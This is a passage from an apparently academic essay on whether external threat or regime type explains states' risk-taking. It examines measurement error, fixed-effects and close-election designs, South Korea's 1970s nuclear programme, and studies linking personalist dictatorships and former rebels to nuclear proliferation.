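The score also depends on how it is calculated. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, found that a 1997 version of the formula swaps the two states, so it would measure what a state could gain by challenging others rather than its own exposure. There is also more than one way to calculate alliance similarity, and *Collaborative Research on the Expected Utility Theory of War* describes a project to produce new risk scores using a different similarity measure.

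### Weitsman and Shambaugh's finding

Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, used this score to ask why some states adopt policies that seem certain to end in disaster while others are more cautious. They studied countries involved in Europe from 1816 to 1992. They took their regime data from Polity III, an earlier edition of Polity, and examined both the overall level of democracy and its components. Because critics of democratic peace theory had argued that a state's strategic situation affects the mechanisms behind the theory, they also tested whether strategic variables altered the relationship between regime type and risk-taking.

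They found that democracy was associated with risk aversion regardless of the strategic context. States moving from autocracy to democracy were more willing to take risks than states with more stable governments. The components of democracy had different effects, which is another reason not to rely on the total Polity score.

The main result is that the difference between regimes did not disappear when the strategic context changed. This is evidence against the override claim only if the score measures something other than strategic context.

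### Does the score measure risk or position?

Suppose two states are equally cautious, and V could lie between 2 and 10 for each. The first finds willing allies and lowers its V to 3. The great powers refuse to ally with the second, so the lowest it can reach is 8. Both have chosen the safest alliances available to them, yet the first scores −0.75 and the second scores 0.5. The score is calculated as if a state could have chosen any of the simulated sets of alliances, but an alliance needs the other side's consent. O'Neill similarly objected that a state may look cautious simply because it was lucky in the configuration of political forces.

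Other countries' decisions can also change a state's score. In 1890 Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse, which helped France gain Russia as an ally by 1894. The new alliance would have changed France's score even if French leaders were just as cautious as before.

The score can also stay much the same when it ought to change. O'Neill mentions the common view that Khrushchev accepted risks and Brezhnev avoided them. Soviet alliances hardly changed when Brezhnev took over in 1964, so a score built from them could not show much difference between the two men.

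These problems could account for both of Weitsman and Shambaugh's main results. After 1949 many European democracies belonged to NATO, and the similar alliances and powerful protection it gave them could alone have made them look cautious. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, dissolved in 1991 while several of its members were becoming democracies. Those new democracies could have looked more reckless because they had just lost their allies. Comparing NATO members with each other would be a useful check, because Portugal joined in 1949 as a dictatorship and Spain became a democracy several years before it joined in 1982.

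Controlling for strategic variables doesn't solve the problem, because power and alliances are already part of Bueno de Mesquita's risk score. The score uses equations from his 1981 book to find the safest and most dangerous alliances. *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, a critique of that book, argues that its theory does not follow from its assumptions and that the version he tested fits a rival theory better. The score is best understood as a measure of diplomatic exposure, so Weitsman and Shambaugh's finding suggests that democracies tended to have safer alliances. It is weak evidence about whether their leaders would have skipped fewer safety tests.

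### How noise creates a regime effect

Even with a perfect measure of risk-taking, random error in the measure of threat can produce a false regime effect. Suppose that threat alone causes risk-taking:

risk = 1 × threat + 0 × regime + luck

Here a higher value of regime means more personalist rule. Threat and regime each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The researcher can't observe the true threat, only a measure of it that includes noise with a variance of 1, so half of the measure's total variance of 2 is noise.

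Because the noise is unrelated to anything else, it does not change the covariances, which show how far two variables move together. Measured threat and risk have a covariance of 1. The covariance of regime and risk is 0.5, and so is that of measured threat and regime. Regression finds the slopes t for threat and r for regime that satisfy

2t + 0.5r = 1

0.5t + r = 0.5.

The estimated effect of threat is t = 0.43, less than half its true size, and the estimate for regime type is r = 0.29, although its true effect is zero.

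This happens because regime type contains information about the true threat that the noisy measure does not capture. Among states with the same measured threat, the more personalist ones tend to be in greater danger, so they take more risks. A larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure of 0.29. Weitsman and Shambaugh's main result could arise in the same way. If their strategic variables were noisy, democracy would still seem to matter after they controlled for those variables.

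The error can also exaggerate the effect of threat. If regime type were the only cause, and the regime measure contained the noise, the slopes would be 0.43 for regime and 0.29 for threat. Comparing the two causes therefore favours whichever is measured better. Random error in the measure of risk makes both estimates less precise without biasing them, but systematic error does bias them, as when dictatorships hide their accidents.

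Noise also makes the override claim harder to test, because the test uses the product of threat and regime. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not noise. If threat has a reliability of 0.5 and regime 0.8, and the two are uncorrelated and centred on their averages, their product has a reliability of only 0.4. If the gap between regimes does shrink under pressure, a study could easily miss the change.

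### Reducing the error

Using several measures of threat is the simplest remedy. If two measures have equally large but unrelated errors, averaging them halves the error variance. In the example, the slopes become 0.60 for threat and 0.20 for regime. Averaging four such measures gives slopes of 0.75 and 0.125.

Researchers can do better by using one measure to correct another. They predict the first measure from the second and from regime type, then use the prediction in place of the first measure. In a large sample this gives the correct slopes of 1 and 0 if the two measures' errors are unrelated. The errors in a dispute count and a rivalry list compiled from the same disputes would be related, so a dispute count and a government's intelligence estimates would be a better pair.

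Researchers can estimate the size of the error by comparing their measure, for a sample of cases, with archived intelligence reports and records of what the rival was planning. They should do this without knowing what risks the government took, because knowing could influence their judgement of the threat. If they find that half the variance is noise, they can replace the 2 in the first equation with 1, and the slopes again become 1 and 0. But the archives may not be representative. Democracies tend to release records on a schedule, while a dictatorship's files may become available only after it has collapsed. The error that researchers find in democratic cases may therefore be smaller than the error in other cases.

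Where no such check is possible, researchers can report bounds, the range of results that plausible amounts of error would allow. In the example, assuming a reliability of 0.8 gives a regime effect of 0.22, and assuming 0.4 gives −0.18. The estimate is positive only if the reliability is above 0.5. Studies that control for threat should report this threshold so that readers can judge whether the measure is accurate enough to support a regime effect.

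## Following one state while its threat or its leadership changes

A country's coastline, its neighbours, the traditions of its officer corps and much else that is hard to measure barely change from year to year, even when the leader changes. A researcher who compares a state only with itself can therefore leave them out. If the regime stays the same while a threat grows, a change in risk-taking is evidence about systemic pressure. If the leader or the institutions change while the threat stays the same, it is evidence about how the country is ruled. The comparison of Stalin's decrees of 1942 and 1945 used the first design, but more than the threat had changed by 1945.

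### Fixed effects and difference-in-differences

Fixed effects are a statistical method that makes this comparison for many states at once. The usual equation is

risk_it = α_i + λ_t + β(threat_it) + γ(regime_it) + e_it

where i is the state and t is the year. Each state has its own baseline, α_i, which absorbs everything about it that never changes. Each year also has a baseline, λ_t, which absorbs whatever affects all states alike, such as the news in 1945 that an atomic bomb would work. The slopes β and γ then show how risk-taking moves when a state's own threat or regime changes, and e_it is luck.

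Suppose an exposed state's threat score rises from 6 to 9 and the number of safety tests it skips rises from 10 to 13. A sheltered state's score rises from 1 to 2 and its skipped tests from 2 to 3. Within each state, one more point of threat goes with one more skipped test. Comparing the two states' averages suggests a larger effect of 1.5 tests per point, because the exposed state averages 6 more points of threat and 9 more skipped tests. The extra half a test per point comes from something constant about the exposed state, perhaps a secretive army, and fixed effects remove it.

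Difference-in-differences is the simplest version of the method. It needs one state whose threat changes, another whose threat doesn't, and an observation of each before and after:

effect = (A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before).

Suppose dictatorship A loses the foreign garrison that protected it, and its skipped tests rise from 6 to 14. Dictatorship B keeps its garrison, and its skipped tests rise from 5 to 8. The estimated effect of losing the garrison is the difference between the two increases, 8 − 3, or 5 more skipped tests.

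That answer is right only if A's skipped tests would also have risen by 3 had the garrison stayed. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what A would have done, so researchers usually check whether the two states moved together in earlier years. This check is useful, but it can't rule out the effect of something else that happened to A when the garrison left. The answer also depends on whether the two states would have changed by the same number or the same percentage. If A's count would have risen by 60%, as B's did, it would have reached 9.6, and the effect is 4.4 skipped tests.

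One such comparison estimates the effect of pressure on only one kind of regime, so a researcher testing the override claim has to repeat it for constrained governments. If losing a garrison adds 5 skipped tests under personalist rule and 9 under constrained rule, and personalist governments skipped more tests to begin with, pressure has narrowed the gap between them by 4 tests.

Differences in when threats begin can also produce errors. Suppose threat adds 2 skipped tests in its first year and 6 by its second. State C comes under threat in 1970 and state D in 1971. Between 1970 and 1971, D's count rises by 2 and C's by 4, so a researcher who uses C as the comparison will conclude that threat reduced D's count by 2. An ordinary fixed-effects regression makes some such comparisons whenever threats begin in different years. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing newly threatened states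 only with states that are not yet under threat.

Fixed effects also discard a lot of information. A state that was a democracy throughout the period provides no direct information about γ, so the estimate comes from countries that changed regime, and those countries may be unusual. Researchers could mistake the turmoil of a transition, which Weitsman and Shambaugh linked to greater risk-taking, for an effect of the new regime. When the unit is a pair of states, scholars dispute whether fixed effects discard too much information to be useful.

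Measurement noise also biases estimates more when a study follows changes within states. Suppose the true threat has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is lasting differences between states and 0.2 is change within them, and the measure adds fresh noise each year with a variance of 0.2. Across all the data, 83% of the measure's variance comes from true threat. Once fixed effects remove the lasting differences, only half of the remaining variance does, and the estimated effect of threat falls to about half its true size. A within-state study may therefore find a weak effect of threat only because yearly changes in threat are hard to measure.

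### What military spending shows

Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) give the best-known estimate of how governments respond to changes in danger, using the 165 countries and the predicted risk of a fatal dispute described earlier. They controlled for each country's economic output, its friends' and rivals' military spending, any ongoing fighting, and democracy. A one-percentage-point rise in the predicted risk was associated with a rise of about 3% in military spending, and more democratic countries tended to spend less.

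The two results are in different units, but they can be compared by converting changes in spending into changes in predicted risk. If the 3% increase per point compounds, a 10-point rise in risk adds about a third to the budget. A regime change that cut spending by a quarter would have the same effect as a fall of about 10 points, which would be a very large change in risk for most countries.

Because the threat measure partly reflects democracy, the estimated effect of threat probably includes some of the effect of democracy. The 3% is a within-state effect only if the regression gives each country its own baseline. Otherwise, it partly reflects differences between countries like Israel and countries like Iceland.

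Even a perfect estimate would be weak evidence about risk-taking, since most military spending pays for wages, pensions and ordinary equipment. A government might spend more because it is cautious and stores its warheads safely, or less because it is reckless and skips tests. Governments may also choose a dangerous weapon because it costs less than a large army. Foreign aid makes spending figures even harder to interpret. When the United States withdrew troops from South Korea in the early 1970s, it planned to give the country $200 million a year in military aid from 1971 to 1975, so South Korea's own budget might not have shown its full response to the withdrawal.

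### South Korea and the American withdrawal

South Korea looks like a good case for a within-state comparison because it faced the same hostile neighbour throughout, while its protector, the United States, changed its policy at a known time. General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961 and ruled until 1979. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops, and the 7th Infantry Division left in 1971. According to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han 2020), Park approved a plan to develop nuclear weapons on 8 September 1972. Under the plan, South Korea would buy reactors from Canada and technology from France to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plan counts as risk-taking because its discovery could have cost South Korea the alliance on which its defence still depended.

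The evidence for the start of the programme is thinner than that exact date suggests. Han takes the date from a 2016 magazine article based on memoirs. In *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, Burr (2017) collects declassified American documents and warns that South Korean records of Park's decisions may not exist. The American documents begin late. In July 1974 the embassy in Seoul had only a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted the ability to build a bomb. By November, according to a report prepared for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977.

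In 1970, the reliability of the United States changed more than the hostility of North Korea. Engel (2016), in *Viewing Seoul from Saigon*, cites an American commander's report that counted about 80 incidents along the border between the Koreas in 1965 and 1966 combined, and more than 280 in the first half of 1967. In January 1968, North Korean commandos attacked the presidential residence to try to kill President Park. A researcher who measured threat by counting clashes would see a sharp rise several years before South Korea's nuclear plan and could miss the American withdrawal.

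The withdrawal is also a poor dividing line between before and after. Jang (2016), in *The Evolution of U.S. Extended Deterrence and South Korea's Nuclear Ambitions*, argues that Park's doubts about the United States grew during the 1960s and led to the nuclear decision, even though American nuclear weapons were still in South Korea. Engel describes one likely source of those doubts. In February 1968 the South Korean prime minister suggested that his parliament might force him to bring troops home from Vietnam, and the American envoy Cyrus Vance told him that the United States would then withdraw its troops from Korea. If Park was already losing confidence by 1968, a comparison that starts in 1970 will understate the effect of abandonment. A rival's surprise breakthrough reduces this problem because the government has less time to adjust in advance.

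A comparison state for a difference-in-differences estimate is also hard to find. President Nixon announced in July 1969 that America's Asian allies would have to take more responsibility for their own defence, a policy soon known as the Nixon Doctrine. The countries most like South Korea therefore received much the same shock.

### Park's regime changed too

On 17 October 1972, 39 days after he reportedly approved the nuclear plan, Park declared martial law and dissolved the National Assembly. The new constitution, named Yushin ("revitalising"), let him appoint a third of the Assembly, govern by emergency decree and stay in office without facing the voters again. South Korea had held elections since 1963, and the Assembly had voted on each deployment of troops to Vietnam. Treating Park's rule as constant because he stayed in power would overlook the loss of these constraints.

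In the interaction model, South Korea moved from low threat and a partly constrained government to high threat and a personalist one. The resulting change in risk-taking is the effect of threat (b) plus the effect of regime (c) plus their interaction (d). With the invented figures used earlier, the chance of taking the risk would rise from 2% to 24%. Because threat and regime changed together, this case alone can't show how much of the 22-point rise is due to each of the three terms.

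Historians' explanations of Yushin imply different causal diagrams. Park cited the threat from North Korea, and some scholars point to the American withdrawal and to Nixon's opening to China, which had fought against South Korea twenty years earlier. If they are right, pressure produced the personalist regime, and whatever that regime added to the nuclear effort belongs to the total effect of pressure. Others stress that Park had nearly lost the 1971 presidential election to Kim Dae-jung. On that account, he concentrated power to keep his job, and the regime was a separate cause that coincided with the pressure.

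Engel favours the international explanation without ruling out the domestic one. He adds that the way the United States treated South Korea during the Vietnam War led Park to believe the Americans would hardly resist if he ended democracy. American disengagement may therefore have both made South Korea less safe and removed a restraint on its leader.

The order of events helps a little. If the September date is right, Park approved the plan before the Yushin constitution existed, so the constitution did not cause his decision. But constraints on him were weakening well before October 1972. He had changed the existing constitution in 1969 to allow himself a third term, and had declared a national emergency in December 1971. Most of the work on the programme also took place under Yushin, so the new regime may have helped sustain an effort it did not start.

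### Shorter periods within the Korean case

The years from 1973 to 1979 are more useful, because Park's powers changed little while the American commitment rose and fell.

| Period | Outside pressure | Rule | Nuclear effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to September 1972 | The United States withdraws a division | Elected president whose powers are growing | Park approves a plan |
| 1973 to 1976 | South Vietnam falls; the United States then threatens and reassures Park | Yushin | Park seeks a French reprocessing plant, then loses it |
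| 1977 to 1979 | President Carter plans to withdraw the remaining ground troops, then suspends the plan | Yushin | Suspicious research continues |
| 1980 to 1987 | A new ruler needs American support | Chun Doo-hwan, another general | Chun closes the research bodies |
| Since 1987 | North Korea builds its own bomb | Elected governments | No official weapons programme |

In 1975 the United States set out to stop the programme. It pressed France and Canada to withhold equipment and made a $275 million loan for a nuclear power station conditional on ending the weapons effort. Han reports that Kissinger also threatened to end the alliance. South Korean officials insisted at first that the French plant was for research, and their ambassador in Washington argued that it was too small to make weapons material. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, replied that a year of uninterrupted operation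 could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki, and the ambassador conceded the point. The South Korean parliament had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, and France suspended the reprocessing contract in 1976.

Washington offered reassurance as well. In August 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told South Korea that the nuclear umbrella would remain and troop withdrawals would stop. Park had said in June that South Korea would develop nuclear weapons if it lost the umbrella. If the reassurance changed his mind, the case supports the systemic account in its simplest form, because less danger led to less risk-taking. If the threats changed his mind, outside pressure still mattered, but it came from an ally and pushed towards restraint. It is hard to separate the two using the records of 1975, because Washington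 used both in the same months. Either way, Park gave up a reprocessing plant because of what a foreign government did, although nobody at home could have stopped him.

President Carter's plan to withdraw from South Korea was close to a second trial. In March 1977 he announced that he would remove American ground troops and tactical nuclear weapons within about five years. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, which draws on CIA documents and embassy cables, reports that proliferation activity continued after 1976, partly in response to the American withdrawal. Park's powers had changed little, so this looks like an effect of pressure, but the institute that later came under suspicion for reprocessing and enrichment research was founded in December 1976, three months before Carter's announcement. Park may have expected the withdrawal, since Carter had campaigned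 on it, or he may never have stopped seeking a bomb.

After Park's death in 1979, General Chun Doo-hwan seized power and dismantled what was left of the programme. In September 1980 he closed the country's nuclear research centre, which reopened under a name without the word "atomic". In 1981 a third of the defence development agency's missile staff lost their jobs. Han attributes this mainly to Chun's need for American political support after his coup. On this account, a general with few domestic constraints chose the safer course because his hold on power was weak.

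South Korea's nuclear weapons programme ended under Park and Chun, before mass protests brought democracy in 1987, so democracy cannot explain why it stopped. Comparing the dictator who sought the bomb under threat with the elected presidents who did not could therefore overstate the effect of regime type. Democracy could still help to explain why no government has restarted the programme. Han found no official attempt to revive it in the three decades after 1987, even as North Korea tested nuclear weapons.

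The alliance is a strong rival explanation for that restraint. Elected presidents inherited American protection and an economy that depended on foreign trade, and leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have put both at risk. The threat also changed. In 1991 the United States announced that it would remove its tactical nuclear weapons from South Korea, and the elected government of Roh Tae-woo responded by renouncing reprocessing and enrichment. Park had responded to a troop withdrawal by ordering the development of a bomb. The contrast favours the regime account, but other conditions also differed in 1991, when most American troops stayed, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and Seoul expected North Korea to disarm in return.

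Democratic restraint has since faced a harder test. Lind and Press (2025) point out that since the early 1990s the umbrella has rested mainly on American forces far from the peninsula. Lee's *Growing Divergence* (2025) describes a decline in South Koreans' confidence in American protection despite new consultations and more visible deployments. The override claim would gain support if an elected government started a weapons programme after a large American withdrawal, while the regime account would gain support if such a government held back even after losing the alliance altogether.

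### Close elections

Park's case shows how rarely a country's leadership changes while everything else stays the same. A country may elect a hawkish president because voters expect a war, and the war may then come for the reasons they feared rather than because of the president. Close elections better isolate the change in leadership. They are a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one cause almost as if by chance. When a few thousand votes decide the result, the voters' mood and the country's rivals should be about the same whichever candidate wins.

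Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. They line up elections by one type of candidate's margin of victory and look for a jump in later conflict at zero:

effect = average conflict after narrow wins − average conflict after narrow losses.

Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2019), in *Is There a War Party?*, applied the design to presidential elections that were nearly toss-ups. Countries that narrowly elected right-wing candidates became more aggressive, and those that narrowly elected a challenger party became much more likely to start military disputes, especially in the new leader's first year. The second finding shows why a simple before-and-after comparison misleads, since any change of party may temporarily raise the risk of disputes, whatever the new leader is like.

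In a later study, *Leader age and international conflict* (2024), Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager looked at close elections between candidates of very different ages. They found that countries were much less likely to enter military conflicts when the older candidate narrowly won. They describe the sample as fairly representative of democracies.

Both results count against the strongest version of the systemic account, in which almost any government would respond to a given situation in the same way. Different winners behaved differently even when they had the same rivals, geography and constitution. The results do not measure the effect of regime type, because every winner led a democracy, and a 45-year-old president faces the same courts and legislature as a 70-year-old one.

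In the age study, the estimated effect was much larger in presidential democracies where the president's party also controlled the legislature, perhaps because those presidents faced fewer constraints. It was also larger in more consolidated democracies, where leaders may feel more secure in office. This is what one would expect if domestic institutions limit how far leaders can turn their own inclinations into policy. But chance decided only which candidate won, not which countries had united governments, and those countries may differ in other ways.

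Designs that use only close national elections have the problem of small samples. Suppose a researcher had 50 such elections, and conflict followed 40% of the younger candidates' wins and 20% of the older candidates' wins. The 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 25 points. In samples that small, only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance, so published effects tend to be too big, and their direction is more trustworthy than their size. Testing the override claim would require dividing the sample again, to see whether the winner's age or party matters less in countries that were already in danger.

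An older winner may also have more experience, belong to a different party or have served in a war, and the design does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of age. *Seeing Like a District* examines what close elections can and cannot show about leaders' characteristics, and includes the study of party among its examples. The safest reading is that electing the older candidate made conflict less likely, which does not show that ageing itself makes a leader cautious.

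The result of a close race may not be random either. Caughey and Sekhon (2011), in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, showed that narrow winners and narrow losers in US House elections differed in ways the design assumes they do not. Political scientists later examined other American elections, and elections in nine other countries, and found no similar pattern. That makes the problem less worrying for presidential races, though a president who controls the election authorities has more ways to win a close count than a member of Congress does.

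### Assassinations that succeed or fail

To study what happens when a dictator leaves office, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) compares successful assassination attempts with failed ones. Once an assassin has fired, luck often decides whether the leader lives. Close elections can't be used here, because dictators don't usually hold elections they could narrowly lose. Comparing countries that had an attempt with countries that didn't would confuse the effect of the killing with the effect of existing trouble, because attempts are more common in troubled countries.

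"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful and failed assassinations using 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed their target. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed, and the shift lasted. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. The comparison would be biased if surviving leaders had better bodyguards because they ran more repressive states, so it is important to check that the two groups of countries were similar before the attempts.

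The main difficulty in using assassinations to study regime type is that a successful one replaces the leader and sometimes the institutions, so a later change in risk-taking could come from either. Suppose that killing an autocrat reduced the chance of a dangerous weapons programme by 5 percentage points. If the whole reduction came from the 13-point increase in moves to democracy, each extra move would have to lower the chance by about 38 points (5 / 0.13). An effect that large is hard to believe, so part of the reduction would probably come from the change of leader or the confusion that follows a killing. Foreign rivals may also behave differently while a new ruler is establishing control, which would change the threat.

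In August 1974 a gunman shot at Park, missed, and killed his wife. The nuclear effort continued. In October 1979 the head of Park's intelligence service shot him dead, and within a year Chun was closing the laboratories. This fits the idea that the programme depended on Park personally, but it is poor evidence for a regime effect, because one general replaced another and democracy did not arrive for eight more years. Carter had also suspended the troop withdrawals a few months before Park's death, so the threat and the leader changed in the same year.

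## Comparing many countries: who sought nuclear weapons

The threat to South Korea and its regime both changed within a few years, so researchers could not separate their effects by studying its history alone. Comparing many countries helps because some dictators have been fairly safe and some elected governments have been in great danger. Most such studies use the country-year as the unit, so Brazil in 1978 is one observation and Brazil in 1979 is another. For each observation, the researcher records how the country was ruled, what threats it faced and whether it was trying to build a nuclear weapon. Trying to build one counts as risk-taking because it can bring sanctions, drive away an ally or provoke an attack, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

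### Why early studies found no regime effect

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, measured democracy with the Polity index and found that neither democracy nor a move towards it clearly affected whether a country explored the nuclear option or actively pursued a weapon. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, studied having a weapons programme separately from having weapons, and found that democracy made a negligible difference to both. In a 2011 review, Sagan listed as one of the field's few points of agreement that democracies and autocracies behave similarly.

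Democracy could make a state either more or less likely to seek nuclear weapons. A free press and an active legislature make it harder for scientists and officers to run a secret programme. But nuclear weapons have often been popular in France, India and Pakistan, so an elected government may gain votes by building them. If these influences roughly cancel out, the average effect of democracy will be close to zero.

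Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, offered a different explanation, which is that earlier studies had put very different dictatorships in one group. Suppose that democracies spend 2% of their years seeking a bomb. Three-quarters of dictatorships do the same, but the remaining quarter, which are personalist, spend 7%. The average for all dictatorships is then

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 7% = 3.25%.

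A comparison of democracies with dictatorships would show a gap of 1.25 percentage points, although the gap for personalist regimes is 5 points. So few countries have sought nuclear weapons that a researcher could easily mistake the smaller gap for no gap.

### Why a personalist ruler might want a bomb

Way and Weeks argue that personalist rulers have stronger motives to seek nuclear weapons and face fewer constraints. A dictator who fears a coup has reason to keep his army weak, which leaves him poorly protected against an invasion. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even between senior officers, which made it almost impossible for Iraqi commanders to plan or train together. A nuclear weapon offers protection without the same danger, because the scientists who build it are less able than generals to overthrow him. He also faces fewer constraints because nobody at home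 can refuse him the money. North Korea spent heavily on its programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

Under this argument, foreign pressure and regime type are hard to separate. The danger comes from abroad, but it threatens the ruler more than the country, and a different government might not face it. A dictator's fear that foreigners will remove him for being a dictator is therefore part of the total effect of his regime, not of systemic pressure.

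### How Way and Weeks set up the comparison

The detailed figures for the years 1946 to 2009 come from their draft of January 2012, also called *Making it Personal* (2012). To decide which regimes were personalist, they used eight questions from data that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had collected:

- Does access to high office depend on the leader's personal favour?
- Do country specialists regard the politburo, or its equivalent, as a rubber stamp?
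- Does the leader personally control the security forces?
- If there is a ruling party, does the leader choose most of its top committee?
- Does the successor or heir come from the first leader's family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group?
- Has the leader disrupted the normal military hierarchy or created forces loyal to himself?
- Has the regime killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other regions or groups?
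- If the leader is a soldier, has he shut the officer corps out of most decisions?

None of the questions is about foreign policy, which reduces the risk of circular coding. The index classes Stalin and Mao as personalist but not Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin, who also led communist parties. For the years after 1999, Way and Weeks used another scholar's update of the regime data and did not have answers to the individual questions. They followed their sources and did not class Iran under Ayatollah Khomeini as personalist, although they note that many scholars would.

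Scholars also disagree about who sought a bomb and when, so Way and Weeks ran every analysis with two sets of dates. An updated version of Singh and Way's list includes Libya, Egypt, Argentina and Australia. Jo and Gartzke leave out those four and include Sweden, Romania and Yugoslavia. South Korea's dates are 1970 to 1978 in the first list and 1972 to 1975 in the second. Park's nuclear plan and his new constitution both date from 1972, so yearly data can't show which came first.

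Way and Weeks controlled for threat by counting the countries that each state bordered by land or across less than 25 miles of sea. They preferred this to a count of disputes or rivalries because a state's regime type is less likely to affect its borders. They also controlled for the number of years since the country had last sought a bomb, because a government with a programme last year will probably still have one this year. Some of their models added military capabilities and income per person. Way and Weeks dropped each country from the data once it had a weapon.

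### The size of the personalist gap

| Measure | Dates that include Libya | Dates that leave Libya out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of personalist regime-years spent seeking a bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of other regime-years spent seeking a bomb | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds ratio, simplest model | 11 | 25 |
| Odds ratio, economic controls added and the smallest economies removed | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| Odds ratio, each country compared only with itself | 19 | 46 |
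| Ratio of the yearly chances of starting a programme, simplest model | 2.49 | 2.39 |

The odds ratios comparing personalist regimes with all others are larger than the raw percentages suggest, since 7% against 2.1% is an odds ratio of only 3.5. Part of the difference arises because adding any strong predictor to a logistic regression, such as the time since a country last had a programme, tends to raise the odds ratio for regime type even if the predictor isn't a confounder. The raw percentages therefore give a better sense of scale.

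Between the simplest models and those with economic controls, the odds ratio falls from 11 to about 5 in one comparison and from 25 to about 6 in another. Way and Weeks traced almost all of this drop to missing data. Economic figures were unavailable for the years after 2000, so including them removed nearly a decade in which North Korea, a personalist regime, was still seeking a bomb. By one set of dates, Libya, also personalist, was still seeking one too. The effect keeps the same direction across these models, but its size depends heavily on a few governments in a few years.

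Ordinary dictatorships looked much more like democracies. Their odds of seeking a bomb were about 1.5 times those of democracies using one set of dates and 1.9 times using the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. This fits the idea that earlier studies may have missed the effect because they grouped all dictatorships together, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between ordinary dictatorships and democracies.

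In the published article, Way and Weeks keep the draft's main conclusion. They write that personalist regimes are "substantially more likely" to pursue nuclear weapons, and that the finding holds across different programme dates and a range of models.

### Starting a programme or failing to finish one

A government can spend many years seeking a bomb because it is eager or because it is incompetent. Suppose that every kind of government starts a programme once in 200 regime-years, but that personalist programmes last 14 years and others about four. Personalist governments would then spend 7% of their years seeking a bomb, and other governments about 2%. This is almost exactly the raw gap in the table, even though personalist rulers in this example are no more willing than others to start a programme.

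Nuclear weapons programmes differ widely in length. In the set of dates that includes Libya, its programme ran from 1970 to 2003 and never produced a weapon, while North Korea's ran from 1980 to 2005 before it succeeded. Together they account for 60 of about 246 years of pursuit worldwide between 1946 and 2009. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on Iraq and Libya, which Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation introduces in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, examines why some dictators come close to a bomb and others fail completely. She describes personalist leaders as dominating decisions at the expense of formal state institutions, and a long technical project needs those institutions.

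To address this problem, Way and Weeks dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. The effect remained large each time, though they did not report dropping several at once. They also counted years of possessing a weapon along with years of seeking one, so that governments that built one quickly would not seem less interested.

Their most useful check was a Cox model, which estimates how likely a country is to start a programme in a given year if it has not already started one. The programme's length does not affect the estimate. In the simplest version, personalist regimes were 2.49 times as likely as others to start. Other versions gave ratios between 2.39 and 3.20.

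These estimates are based on only 17 starts with one set of dates and 15 with the other. The ratio of 2.49 has a p-value of 0.071 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 6.7, so the data are compatible with both no effect on starting and a very large one. The estimated effects are in the same direction in every version, which is mildly reassuring, but the versions reuse the same few starts and are far from independent tests. The evidence that personalist regimes spend longer seeking nuclear weapons is stronger than the evidence that they are more willing to start.

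### Former rebels

Some of the gap may come from the kind of person who becomes a personalist ruler. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 and found that those who had taken part in a rebellion were 6.42 times as likely as others to pursue nuclear weapons. Their definition of a rebel includes anyone who had tried to overthrow a government, so it covers Park, who took power in a coup.

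They give two reasons for the difference. Former rebels know how easily a government can fall, so they value independence and distrust allies' promises of protection. Former rebels have also risked death for a political goal, and those who became leaders had usually succeeded. Mao's military successes, for example, made him confident about choices that looked dangerous to outsiders.

Countries led by former rebels may have other reasons to want a bomb. Fuhrmann and Horowitz therefore controlled for civil war, regime type and whether the leader had entered office irregularly. They report that the result also held when they compared leaders of the same country and when they matched rebels with similar leaders who had never rebelled. Although the study covers 1,322 leaders, the small number of countries that sought a bomb limits its evidence too.

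The role of rebel experience in estimating the regime effect depends on whether the leader or the personalist regime came first. If a personalist system brings former rebels to power, their rebel experience is part of how the system selects leaders, and so part of the regime's total effect. If a former rebel takes power and then builds a personalist regime, his rebel experience may be a confounder. Way and Weeks did not include rebel experience in their models, so their results do not show how much of the gap it explains.

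The most informative leaders are those who either led a personalist regime or were former rebels, but not both. Kim Jong-il inherited a personalist regime without having rebelled against anyone, and he continued the North Korean programme. Charles de Gaulle, whom Fuhrmann and Horowitz count as a former rebel, led a democracy and completed the French bomb. But both sets of dates have France starting its pursuit in 1954, four years before he returned to power, so his background can't explain why it began. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that removing de Gaulle, or all French leaders, did not significantly change their results.

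### How well these findings predict

Fuhrmann (2015) advises officials to be especially worried about proliferation when a former rebel governs a country. He also suggests that Ukraine would probably have been much less likely to return its Soviet nuclear weapons to Russia if a former rebel had been in charge. His advice to officials depends on how well a statistical pattern predicts cases outside the data that produced it.

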